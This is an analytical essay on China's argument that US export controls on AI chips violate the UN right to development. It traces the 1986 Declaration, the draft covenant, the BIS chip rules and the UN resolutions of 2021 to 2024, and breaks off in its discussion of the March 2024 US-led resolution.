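# China's right-to-development argument against controls on AI chips

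## The right to development and the controls on AI chips

The right to development, which the United Nations General Assembly proclaimed in 1986, is the human right of every person and all peoples to take part in development and share in its benefits. Since October 2022, the United States has required a government licence to ship the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Chinese diplomats now invoke the right to development against the United States. They argue that such controls hold back China and other developing countries, and that no state may do this to another. US officials reply that the controls keep militarily useful technology from a rival.

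The dispute began on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department announced that companies would need permits to send China certain chips used for training AI systems and for supercomputers. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded the next day. She said the United States "politicizes and weaponizes" science and trade to protect its technological hegemony, but "it will not be able to stop China's development". Most of the rest of her complaint, as Jeong reported it in *China Says US Semiconductor Export Controls Are "Self-Blockade and Self-Harm"*, was commercial: unfair competition, broken trade rules, harm to Chinese and American companies, and shocks to supply chains. In that account, she did not speak of a right to development.

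A year later, a complaint on behalf of Chinese chip buyers was becoming one on behalf of the developing world. Washington tightened the controls on 17 October 2023, and the next day China's commerce ministry denounced "unilateral bullying". Also on the 18th, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of Chinese proposals on how states should manage the technology, at a Beijing forum for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The state-run Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023) contrasted the two events, presenting China as open to all countries and the United States as imposing a blockade. How much the UN right to development can add to China's complaint depends on what states agreed in 1986.

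### The 1986 Declaration

The idea of a right to development came out of decolonisation. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments of newly independent states complained that political independence had not brought them economic independence. The Senegalese jurist Keba M'baye put this complaint in legal form in 1972 by proposing a human right to development, and African states included the right in their regional human rights charter in 1981. On 4 December 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development by 146 votes to one, with the United States voting against. *Declaration on the Right to Development*, a note by Surya Subedi for the UN's legal library, records that eight states abstained, including Japan, West Germany, the United Kingdom and Israel.

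Article 1 gives the right to "every human person and all peoples". *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development* (Mussi, 2026) describes this wording as a compromise between developed states, which held that human rights belong to individuals, and developing states, which wanted a collective right. The drafters left "peoples" undefined, but a people need not be a state. In the best-known case on the subject, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which hears complaints under the African charter, found in 2009 that Kenya had violated the right to development of the Endorois, an indigenous community whom the government had moved off their ancestral land. The charter is a different text, so the decision does not settle the meaning of the Declaration. But Subedi also finds no explicit mention of the state as a holder of the right, though he allows that one can read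 states into it because Article 2 gives them a right to make national development policy and because "peoples" is such an open word.

Nearly all the duties in the 1986 declaration fall on states. Article 3 makes states primarily responsible for creating the national and international conditions in which people can enjoy the right, and it obliges them to cooperate in removing obstacles to development. A UN task force later divided this responsibility into what states do together, what each does at home, and what each does when its policies affect people outside its jurisdiction. The third part is the strongest support for China's argument in the declaration, because US export controls on chips affect people outside US jurisdiction.

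The duty to cooperate is still not very firm. Article 4 calls for international cooperation to give developing countries "appropriate means and facilities" but does not list them. Mussi finds that even a 2025 study by the UN's own expert body on the right set no minimum level of aid and no enforceable standard. Anyone who argues that a general duty to cooperate includes a duty to sell a particular processor therefore has to supply the intermediate steps. Article 7 makes this harder because it ties the right to international peace and security and to disarmament. A government that withholds a technology because it fears military use is not clearly acting against the Declaration.

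China also could not enforce the Declaration in a court. General Assembly declarations of this kind are recommendations, and Subedi says plainly that this one is not legally binding. Its force is political, and has grown as governments restated the right in the Rio Declaration of 1992, the Millennium Declaration of 2000 and many texts since. Even the United States accepted the right once, at the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna in 1993.

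### The draft covenant

For about two decades, developing countries have tried to turn the Declaration into a treaty. A UN working group under the Pakistani diplomat Zamir Akram produced a final text in July 2023. In *Draft international covenant on the right to development*, Akram (2023) recommended that the Assembly call a conference to conclude the treaty "as soon as possible". The Human Rights Council, the UN's main human rights body, sent the draft to the Assembly that autumn.

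The draft covenant has still not been adopted. Cuba, speaking in November 2024 for the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, said that the negotiation would "doubtless be a complex process", according to Global Policy Forum's *UNGA Third Committee adopts resolution on Right to Development* (2024). Cuba was introducing the resolution *The right to development* (2024), which the full Assembly passed in December by 132 votes to 25, with 30 abstentions. The majority was smaller than in December 2008, when, by Mussi's count, 182 states voted in favour and four, including the United States, voted against. A year after Cuba's speech, a group of non-governmental organisations was still urging ambassadors in New York to adopt the text, in a *Joint letter to advocate for the adoption of the draft international covenant* (2025). At the UN's anniversary meeting in September 2026,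 China's representative, Sun Lei, asked states to advance the "formulation" of a convention, as Zhang (2026) reported in *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development*. On 4 December, the Declaration's fortieth anniversary, a Chinese foundation called for faster drafting and adoption, according to Xinhua's *Report highlights right to development, calls for global cooperation* (2026). Mussi thinks that a long negotiation is as possible as a quick one.

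The draft would give China's diplomats much of what the Declaration lacks. Under Article 8, each party would undertake not to impair another's power to set and carry out its own development priorities, and the drafters expressly included trade and investment. Article 10 would forbid conduct that impairs people's enjoyment of the right, and the official commentary extends this to reasonably foreseeable effects abroad. Under Article 14, using economic measures to coerce a state would violate the right to development.

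Article 14 is probably the weakest of the three grounds for challenging chip controls, though it looks like the most obvious. It covers measures that a government uses to make another state subordinate "the exercise of its sovereign rights", in breach of international law. A government that withholds a product and demands nothing in exchange is not obviously coercing anyone in this sense. China would have to show that the United States was using the chips as leverage. Articles 8 and 10 concern effects instead, so a country that could document a stalled AI programme would have an argument under them.

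Such a claim would still need a state to be brought against. A treaty binds the states that join it, and the only country that voted against the Declaration is unlikely to join. A planned expert body could review requests from people whose right had suffered because states failed to cooperate, and Mussi points out that the drafters deliberately wrote "States" rather than "States Parties" so that the body could also consider the conduct of non-members. But the body would have no power to punish, and she finds it hard to imagine how ordinary rights holders would trace their losses to a failure of cooperation.

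### How China reads the right

China's official doctrine goes further than the Declaration by putting development ahead of other rights and making the country itself a holder of the right to development. The fullest statement of this doctrine is the State Council Information Office's *The Right to Development* (2016), a white paper for the Declaration's thirtieth anniversary. When the Chinese government (2016) announced the paper, officials described development as the Communist Party's top priority and the key to every other problem.

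The white paper states that "the rights to subsistence and development are the primary, basic human rights". It argues that people who lack food and goods can hardly exercise any other right, so a state has to secure development before it can secure the rest, including civil and political rights. As evidence, it cites the 700 million people China had lifted out of poverty in just over thirty years, more than 70 per cent of the global reduction.

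They held that the right is owned by each individual "as well as by the country, the nation and the ...". This wording shifts the right from "all peoples" to the country, which its government represents. They had textual support in the Declaration's preamble, and quoted its line that an equal chance to develop belongs to nations as well as to the people in them.

Ten years later, the doctrine is much the same. On 4 December 2026, the day it called for the covenant, the China Foundation for Human Rights Development published a long report, which 中国军网, the Chinese military's news site, carried in full. The report describes the country's development and the people's right to development as "highly unified". If so, whatever obstructs the Chinese state's plans also obstructs the Chinese people's rights, and there is no need to consult the people separately. Xinhua's Chinese-language summary of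 the report (2026) adds that China's own steady development is meant to help the world withstand protectionism and "technology barriers". Sun Lei had made a similar connection at a UN event on 30 October. "Without development, there would be no human rights to speak of", he said, before rejecting unilateral sanctions and asking for faster technology transfer to close the AI divide. Xinhua's *China calls for stronger global cooperation to advance right to development* (2026) does not report any mention of chips in his remarks.

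China has also worked to get its reading into UN resolutions. In June 2017 the Human Rights Council adopted a Chinese resolution on the contribution of development to the enjoyment of all human rights, by 30 votes to 13 with three abstentions. The opponents included Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In March 2018 the council adopted a second Chinese resolution, on "mutually beneficial cooperation" in human rights, by 28 votes to one with 17 abstentions. The United States cast the vote against, and its delegate argued that such phrases serve autocratic governments at the expense of the people they rule.

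The core of the Western objection is that a government that puts development first can put off free speech or fair trials for as long as it calls itself a developing country. Human rights lawyers can support this objection with the UN's own texts. Under Article 6 of the Declaration, civil and political rights deserve the same attention as economic ones. In Vienna in 1993, states agreed that a lack of development does not justify cutting back recognised human rights. The draft covenant, which China campaigns for, does not allow rights to be ranked either. Akram explained that he had chosen the solemn word "covenant" to emphasise "that there is no priority between human rights".

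Chinese officials do not quite deny any of this. Sun also said in the October speech that different types of rights should be given equal importance, and the white paper states that development and other rights depend on each other. It is hard to see how one right can be equal to the others and also their precondition, unless "precondition" refers only to what poor countries can afford. That claim is fairly uncontroversial, but it does not entitle a government to postpone the other rights.

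This old quarrel matters less for chips than one might expect, because a complaint that a foreign government's rule slows a country's development can be sound even if development ranks no higher than any other right. China does need standing, meaning some ground on which the state may bring the people's claim. The draft covenant is more favourable to China on this point than the critics are. Article 8 recognises that each state has a right to make development policy "on behalf of the rights holders". But the same article requires popular participation in that policy, and Article 4 gives people a right to "active, free and meaningful participation" in development. A state that cites the covenant on behalf of its people can therefore be asked how it consulted them.

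### The chips and the rules

Current AI systems learn by repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until their outputs improve. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and AI chips are processors that carry out many multiplications at once. Developers link thousands of them for a single training run, so they care about the speed of the connections as well as the speed of each chip. They then need more chips to run the finished system for its users. People in the field call this processing power "compute". Most of it comes from chips that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC manufactures in Taiwan.

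In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues US export controls, issued a rule requiring a licence to export a chip to China if it had both connections to other chips carrying at least 600 gigabytes a second and a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. BIS set the 4,800 threshold just below the score of Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, which performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and so scores 312 × 16 = 4,992.

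Because the rule also covered chips that foreign factories make with US technology, TSMC could not simply ship them from Taiwan. Chinese officials call this kind of reach "long-arm jurisdiction". BIS also targeted China's own chip production. Jeong reports that it effectively barred US companies from selling equipment to Chinese makers of the more advanced memory chips and of logic chips at 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean more advanced processes).

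Nvidia soon began offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's processing score but slower connections, at 400 gigabytes a second. The chip met only one of the two tests, so Nvidia could keep selling. The October 2023 rule was largely a response to this. BIS dropped the connection test, kept the 4,800 threshold, and added a test of performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from many smaller chips.

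BIS made another change in 2023 that matters more for the argument at the UN. It extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries, largely because it feared that chips would pass through them to China. A data-centre company in Kazakhstan, Vietnam or Saudi Arabia now needed a US licence too. BIS said it would lean towards approval for countries not under a US arms embargo, so most of them faced paperwork and delay more than outright refusal. Until then, China had been the target and could speak of other developing countries only by analogy. From October 2023 some of them had a licensing rule of their own to complain about, and in January 2025 the US went further and announced caps on how many chips most countries could buy.

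### Official reasons and the safety case

BIS said in October 2022 that it was imposing the controls because China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and decisions, commit human rights abuses, and produce modern weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, gave the same military reasons in 2023 and denied that the aim was to hurt China's economy.

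China's standing reply is that Washington is "overstretching national security" by treating ordinary trade and technology as security matters. The charge has some merit. Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Keeping a wide lead over a whole economy is a broader aim than keeping chips out of weapons laboratories, and Mao's talk of technological hegemony is a hostile but recognisable description of it. US officials can argue in defence of the wide rule that the same chip can process hospital scans or run missile simulations, and that an exporter cannot reliably know which it will do, so a control covering only proven military buyers would be easy to evade.

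China's ranking of rights also bears on the human rights reason for the controls. If police forces use AI chips to watch and detain people, the United States is claiming to protect some rights with a measure that, on China's account, damages another, the right to development. Under Article 3 of the draft covenant, the promotion of certain rights "cannot justify the denial of other human rights". This does not help either government much, because Chinese diplomats could quote it against the controls and American diplomats against the surveillance.

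People concerned with AI safety make a different argument for the controls, mostly outside the rules themselves. They worry that developers may soon build AI systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to make such systems reliably do what people intend, and that the result could be a catastrophe for every country. Competition increases the risk, since a developer that fears being overtaken will cut its testing short. Chips offer a way to intervene because they are physical, countable and made by very few companies, whereas ideas and software spread easily. If rivals have less compute, according to this argument, the leading developers have a longer lead and can use part of it for safety research, or slow down, without losing their position. Each step is open to dispute, especially the last, which assumes that the leaders will use the time for safety rather than to go faster.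 But the argument does not depend on who the rival's customers are. It would still apply to a Chinese laboratory that could prove it had no military or police clients, even though that proof would have answered most of the reasons BIS gave in 2022.

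## From the 2021 UN vote on peaceful uses to the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative

On 24 December 2021, nine months before the first chip rule, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on export controls. *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021) describes it as China's first arms-control proposal at the UN in 30 years. Chinese diplomats argued that governments were abusing controls meant to stop the spread of weapons, and that developing countries were losing access to ordinary technology as a result. They later made much the same complaint about AI chips.

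Chips were not the obvious issue when Geng Shuang, who led the Chinese delegation, told the Assembly's disarmament committee that export controls had begun with "good original intentions" but were "often abused". Kristin Huang reported these remarks in *Aukus in sights as UN backs China on peaceful transfers*, along with the view of Chinese analysts that Beijing was also targeting Aukus, the pact under which the United States and Britain are helping Australia to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. On that view, China was objecting to Washington's sharing of technology with its allies as well as its restrictions on exports to other countries.

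The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) covers "materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes", which could be almost anything. The Assembly noted with concern that "undue restrictions" on exports of such goods to developing countries persist. It did not define "undue", give an example or name a country. It also did not mention AI, semiconductors or a right to development, although it said that exchanging technology helps countries develop, particularly poorer ones.

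The Assembly made its boldest claim in the preamble, where it held that arrangements against the spread of weapons "should ensure that no restrictions are imposed" on peaceful technology that developing countries need for sustainable development. Taken literally, this would rule out any control on such technology. The Assembly was much more careful in the paragraphs that ask governments to act. It urged states not to keep restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", and added that this did not affect their duty to prevent the spread of weapons.

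The United States made promises about access to nuclear, biological and chemical technology in the three treaties that the Assembly recalled at the start of the resolution, but it has made no such promise about processors. A diplomat who wants to call the chip rules incompatible with US obligations therefore has to cite another source, perhaps the trade rules that Mao Ning invoked in October 2022.

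### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China took "peaceful uses", the central phrase of its resolution, from the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In describing China's 2026 report to the treaty's members, the country's foreign ministry called the peaceful use of nuclear energy one of the treaty's three pillars, along with disarmament and non-proliferation.

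Under Article II of the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Under Article III, they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for those purposes. Members may exercise this right only in conformity with their promises not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons.

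The Chinese drafters joined these two phrases and widened them. In their version, the Assembly recognised "the inalienable right of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of technology for peaceful purposes. The resolution extends the right from the treaty's members to every state, including those outside the treaty, and from nuclear energy to every technology. The drafters kept a loose form of the condition, "in accordance with relevant international obligations".

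Widening the right in this way separates it from the obligations that countries accepted in exchange for it. A country seeking nuclear fuel can point to its inspected reactors, but a country seeking AI chips can't offer similar assurance, because no treaty defines peaceful AI and no agency inspects data centres. A government that claims chips on the model of Article IV is therefore claiming a right when nobody has yet defined the obligations it would accept in return.

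The 2021 resolution does not propose an agreement to supply AI chips in exchange for inspections, though countries could try to write one. Buyers might accept limits on what they run and let inspectors check, and sellers would then have to supply the hardware. The hard part would be checking. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its containers, and a country needs special plants to enrich it for a bomb. A data centre gives no such outward sign of its purpose, so inspectors would have to learn what the machines were computing, which most companies and all armed forces would rather keep secret.

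Even in the nuclear trade, suppliers have not read Article IV as a duty to sell whatever a member asks for. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls, and governments outside such groups have long resented them. Speaking in support of China's draft, Iran's delegation complained in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EoV on Draft Resolution on Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2021) of export-control regimes run by "small groupings of countries". Western governments have spent two decades disputing whether Iran's own nuclear programme is peaceful, but the complaint about who makes the rules does not depend on Iran's good faith. The Assembly took up that complaint when it held that control arrangements should be "open to participation by all States".

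### How states voted in 2021

The disarmament committee approved the draft on 3 November 2021 by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation, lists these figures in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2021*. Some newspapers mistook them for the full Assembly's vote. The United Nations announced that December that the Assembly was postponing its own decision until it had a report on the cost. The Assembly then adopted the resolution by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Resolutions of the 76th Session*.

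The 78 votes in favour were few for a resolution written in the name of developing countries. The Group of 77, their main bloc at the UN, has more than 130 members, so over fifty of them did not support the resolution even if all the votes in favour came from the bloc. A week earlier, on 17 December, the Assembly had voted on a text condemning unilateral economic measures used to coerce developing countries. The same UN list records 126 votes in favour, 46 abstentions and only six votes against.

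So a large majority condemned economic pressure on poor countries, but dozens of those governments did not go on to condemn export controls. Some may have valued the controls or run similar ones themselves. Others may have wanted to stay out of a quarrel between China and the United States. These motives can't be distinguished from the vote totals alone, but the totals do show that China could not count on developing countries to support it as a bloc when it moved from a general complaint about economic pressure to one about non-proliferation rules.

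*The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 26 countries that co-sponsored the resolution with China. Half were African, including Algeria, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, and the others included Russia, Pakistan, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa, which have more weight in such debates than most of the co-sponsors, did not join them.

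The United States voted against. It explained its vote in the committee, as did the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, all of which run export controls. Reaching Critical Will also lists explanations from India, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Viet Nam and Ghana. Delegations can explain votes in favour as well as against, so the list does not show how these countries voted, but it suggests that few of them regarded the text as routine. In a separate Assembly vote, 52 states opposed having the Secretary-General collect governments' views, including on which restrictions were undue.

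Singapore voted for the resolution even though it supports export controls. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Singapore's Explanation of Vote After the Vote on L.55* (2021), its delegation said the text was compatible with existing arrangements against the spread of weapons and called for "a robust global export control regime" that would stop illicit trafficking "without hampering legitimate trade". Singapore wanted better export controls and wanted the UN to discuss them, so Chinese officials cannot fairly count a vote like this as a vote against export controls.

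The Chinese government cited the resolution within a week of the vote, in a white paper on its own export controls. In the text, published by China Daily as *China's Export Controls* (2021), it gave the UN "a central role" in balancing non-proliferation against peaceful uses. It also spoke of safeguarding the "legitimate rights of developing countries" to use new technology peacefully. Chinese diplomats would later use similar language about AI.

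### The resolution after the first chip rule

China brought the resolution back to the committee in early November 2022, less than a month after the first chip rule. Li Song, its ambassador for disarmament, said the world had paid too little attention to the "unreasonable restrictions" on developing countries. The summary of his speech in the United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports* does not mention chips.

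Supporters of the Chinese text had grievances of their own and could vote for it without having any view on processors. Iran's delegate complained of US sanctions. Pakistan's delegate said poor countries needed new technology to recover from the pandemic and cope with climate change. He also objected to discriminatory exceptions made for political reasons, probably a reference to the exemption nuclear suppliers gave India in 2008.

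The Czech Republic, speaking for the European Union, opposed the draft. Its delegate argued that China was forcing a false choice between peaceful use and export controls, since the controls keep sensitive goods from "users of concern". One could add that controls also make trade possible, because a supplier that trusts them will sell more freely. This is persuasive for reactor parts, which a government can license buyer by buyer, but less so for a rule meant to keep all buyers in a country, including peaceful ones, from buying the best chips.

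The Czech delegate added that the Secretary-General's report had found no evidence that existing controls were "excessive or undue". This should not count for much either way, because the Secretary-General had not investigated whether particular restrictions were justified. The Assembly had asked him to gather governments' opinions, and the 78-page report, published in 2022, consists largely of their submissions, including those from Britain, the United States and the EU.

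The UN General Assembly adopted the second resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022), on 7 December 2022, two months after the chip rule. It asserts the right more strongly than the first resolution did. The drafters removed the phrase "in accordance with relevant international obligations", the last trace of the treaty's condition in the sentence on the inalienable right. They added that all countries "are entitled to benefit from science and technology", but kept a warning elsewhere in the preamble that states should not abuse the right in order to spread weapons.

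The second resolution asked less of governments. In 2021 the General Assembly had invited them to identify undue restrictions, but in 2022 it only encouraged them to continue their dialogues and look for "gaps and challenges". The 2022 resolution's examples of cooperation were all nuclear, biological or chemical, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical assistance programme. Chinese diplomats may have seen the resolution as an answer to the chip rule, but they did not put that into the text.

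A third version followed at the Assembly's 2024 session, and a fourth in 2026. By then the foreign ministry had connected the resolution with AI. At a ministry briefing on 2 November 2026, after the committee had approved the latest draft, Mao Ning said that it urged states to avoid restrictions at odds with their international obligations. This is essentially the cautious wording of 2021, and it leaves the same gap on chips. But on 4 December, after the full Assembly had adopted the text, her colleague Guo Jiakun spoke of the rapid development of AI and a widening technological gap between North and South. He accused unnamed countries of abusing export controls to build a technological "iron curtain". Xinhua reported that the resolution had passed with a high vote, but gave no figures. That day was the Declaration's fortieth anniversary, but Guo did not mention the right to development in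 Xinhua's report.

### The text of the Global AI Governance Initiative

Chinese diplomats had also been making the complaint in discussions about AI. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Sihao Huang traced it to November 2022, when the foreign ministry submitted a paper on AI ethics in Geneva. He thought most of the paper could have come from an American organisation, but the ministry also denounced the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development". In July 2023, China's ambassador Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony.

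Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after the new chip rule. Despite the timing, the initiative was probably not written in response to the rule, because governments do not usually write programmes this broad overnight and the grievances in it were at least a year old. Huang notes that Britain was to hold its AI Safety Summit two weeks later and that the G7 group of rich democracies was about to resume its own talks on AI rules. China had reason to publish its position before those meetings, with or without a new chip rule.

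The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains eleven proposals. In the fourth, China declares that all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their "size, strength, or social system". Chinese officials have relied on this line since. The phrase "social system" matters to Beijing because it rules out treating a country differently for being a one-party state. In the same proposal, China calls for sharing knowledge about AI and making the technology public on open-source terms, which let anyone use and modify it.

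In the Initiative, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to stop others from developing AI. It also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that create barriers or disrupt the AI supply chain. "Unilateral coercive measures" is the UN's term for sanctions and similar pressure that a state applies without Security Council authority. The text's closest reference to hardware is "supply chain". It does not use the words "chip", "semiconductor" or "export control" or name any country, but readers in October 2023 would probably have understood what it meant without them.

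The phrase "right to development" does not appear in the Initiative either. The 1986 right belongs to persons and peoples and concerns their share in development as a whole, whereas the Initiative's similar-sounding "equal rights to develop and use AI" give countries a right to make and use one technology. A government could use that right to build AI for its police without benefiting its people's development, and a people could enjoy the right to development in a country that builds no AI and buys what it needs abroad. To connect the two rights, a diplomat has to argue that AI is now so important to development that shutting a country out of AI shuts its people out of development too. That may be true, but the Initiative does not contain this argument.

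The equality clause could mean that no country may forbid another to develop AI or, more strongly, that every country should have the means to develop it. China leans towards the stronger reading in the final proposal, which calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries", along with assistance to narrow the gap between rich and poor. But the proposal also concerns participation in governing AI, and opens by calling for a greater "voice of developing countries" in it. Ma Jihua, a Beijing analyst whom the Global Times interviewed on the day, interpreted the proposal that way, saying that countries lagging behind in AI should help to set the rules "instead of being spectators".

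"Equal rules" is probably the most useful phrase for a critic of the chip controls, because BIS sorts countries into groups and treats them differently. US officials could answer that they apply one rule to everyone, and that the outcome differs because the risk of military use or resale to China differs. A government judged to be a higher risk would want to know why Washington alone makes that judgement. Iran and others had asked the same question about export controls in 2021. China's answer in the Initiative is to support discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI.

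None of the eleven proposals would require anyone to sell chips. In the second, China asks suppliers of AI products to respect the sovereignty and obey the laws of the countries they supply. But controlling exports is also a long-established sovereign power, and the text does not explain why the importing country's sovereignty should outweigh the exporting country's.

### Equal access and safety in one text

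The Global AI Governance Initiative addresses the dangers of AI as well as access to it. Its main safety proposal, placed directly after the one on equality, is a system of testing and assessment "based on AI risk levels", with stricter management for some kinds of AI than for others. China says developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also says people should be able to review, monitor and trace what the systems do. Elsewhere, China calls for joint work against the misuse of AI by terrorists and for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, especially among major countries.

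Huang read the Initiative as setting three priorities: access to AI, national sovereignty, and security. He found security the most promising for cooperation, because the testing proposals resembled what Britain, the United States and the European Union were suggesting at the time. He also noticed that the ministry wrote "security" in the official English version, where earlier Chinese statements had used "safety". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, so the change may mean little, but he thought it could reflect a shift from lofty ethical language towards practical concerns.

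Huang was warier about the language of equality. He argued that Beijing could use it to win favour with developing countries and to fight the controls that were holding back its own most advanced AI. The two motives are compatible, and a self-interested argument can still be a good one. Huang called the narrative powerful and advised Western governments to compete with it by offering other countries "equitable, safe, and structured access to AI".

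China's own conduct is a better reason for caution. Huang recalls that in 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration calling for an end to mass surveillance, which would have banned some of China's own practices. According to an editor's note in his article, in the same months as the Initiative, China was urging the world to share AI on open-source terms even though its internet regulator had blocked Hugging Face, an American website where developers do that.

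The Initiative has another weakness, even if China is sincere. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, access and restraint depend on each other, so a country that hides material from inspectors weakens its claim to peaceful nuclear trade. The Initiative lists them separately. China does not make the equal right to develop AI in the fourth proposal conditional on the testing in the fifth, so a country that ignored the fifth would have the same right as one that followed it fully. China also does not explain what should happen if a test showed that a system was too dangerous for anyone to build.

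## The 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity-building

On 1 July 2024, eight months after Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on AI in developing countries. More than 140 states sponsored it, including the United States. China's 2021 resolution on peaceful uses had received only 78 votes, and the United States had opposed it.

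The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known by its number, 78/311, concerns capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions that a country needs to use and govern a technology. It does not contain the phrase "right to development" or mention chips, compute or export controls. If it addressed chip controls, its wide support among governments would make it a strong text to cite against them.

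Like most Assembly resolutions, this one opens with a long list of earlier UN texts. The list includes neither the 1986 Declaration nor China's resolutions on peaceful uses. The resolution's only link to the Declaration is indirect. The Assembly reaffirmed the 2030 Agenda, the UN's development plan, in which governments had named the Declaration as one of several texts that informed the plan.

### From the Initiative to the resolution

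Chinese state media presented the resolution as a UN version of the Initiative. A Xinhua report published in China Daily as *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) said that it "fully embodies the core principles" of Xi's proposals. That fairly describes the general aims, since both texts favour help for poorer countries and a larger role for the UN. But the passages in the Initiative that a critic of the chip controls would want to quote are weaker in the resolution or missing from it.

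In the Initiative, China declared that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and ended by calling for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules". The Assembly kept only the reference to opportunities, emphasising that states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI, "while respecting intellectual property rights". It is much harder to blame another government for a missing opportunity than for a violated right, because a country may lack the opportunity for want of money, engineers or electricity as well as an export licence. In one way the new wording is more demanding, since an equal right to buy processors is of little use to a country that cannot afford them. But the Assembly put the sentence in the preamble, where it gives its reasons, rather than in the numbered paragraphs, where it asks governments to act.

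The loss of "equal rules" probably matters more for chips. If a UN text had included the phrase, China could have cited specific wording against the way BIS groups countries for licensing.

China had also used the Initiative to oppose "unilateral coercive measures" and "exclusive groups", but the resolution contains neither phrase. In the closest passage, the Assembly noted with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder the development of AI and cooperation on it. China and the United States could both accept this wording because the Assembly did not specify which actions it meant. A Chinese diplomat may think of export controls, and an American one of hackers who steal a company's models. The passage adds little to China's case against the chip rules, because China would first have to show that the rules break international law.

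The Assembly encouraged states, developed ones in particular, to increase "the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms". The condition appears both times the resolution mentions transfer. It protects companies from having to hand over their designs. It also seems to protect governments that refuse export licences, because the Assembly was addressing states and those governments have not agreed to any terms. China could answer that Nvidia and its Chinese customers had agreed on terms and that Washington was blocking the sales. That is a reasonable description of the chip trade since 2022, but a paragraph about training courses, policy exchanges and joint laboratories is weak support for an argument against chip controls.

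The Assembly also softened other parts of the Initiative. China had called for making AI technology public on open-source terms. The Assembly instead noted the benefits of open-source software "among other methods and business models", along with its potential risks. It also replaced the Initiative's references to sovereignty and to each country's "social system" with a reference to developing countries' "national needs, policies and priorities".

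China got part of what it wanted on the UN's role. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told reporters that the resolution was meant to highlight the UN's central place in governing AI (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). The Assembly supported "a central and coordinating role" for the UN in "international development cooperation", but for AI it recognised only that the UN system has "an important role" in capacity-building. It did not take up the Initiative's idea of an international institution to govern AI.

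The Assembly also specified that the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". This exclusion may limit the resolution's use against the chip controls more than any of its softer wording does, because BIS gave mostly military reasons for the controls. US officials can say that a resolution on civilian AI does not apply to a rule about military computing. Chinese officials can correctly reply that the rule also stops civilian buyers, but the Assembly gave no guidance on processors that could serve both civilian and military purposes.

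The most promising wording for China's argument is in the fourth numbered paragraph, where the Assembly called on states to "lift obstacles, including through expansion of access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills". A diplomat could stretch this to cover chips, since a data centre is infrastructure and a licensing rule can be an obstacle. But the paragraph's stated purpose is "universal and meaningful digital connectivity", which suggests cables and mobile networks more than processors. The resolution's more than 140 sponsors did not agree to the broader reading by sponsoring it.

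### The American resolution of March 2024

Much of the language in China's resolution was already in an American one. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly had adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, again without a vote. The United States led the drafting, and Lederer counts 123 co-sponsors, including China. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, had worked since December to win China's support. China joined only at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024).

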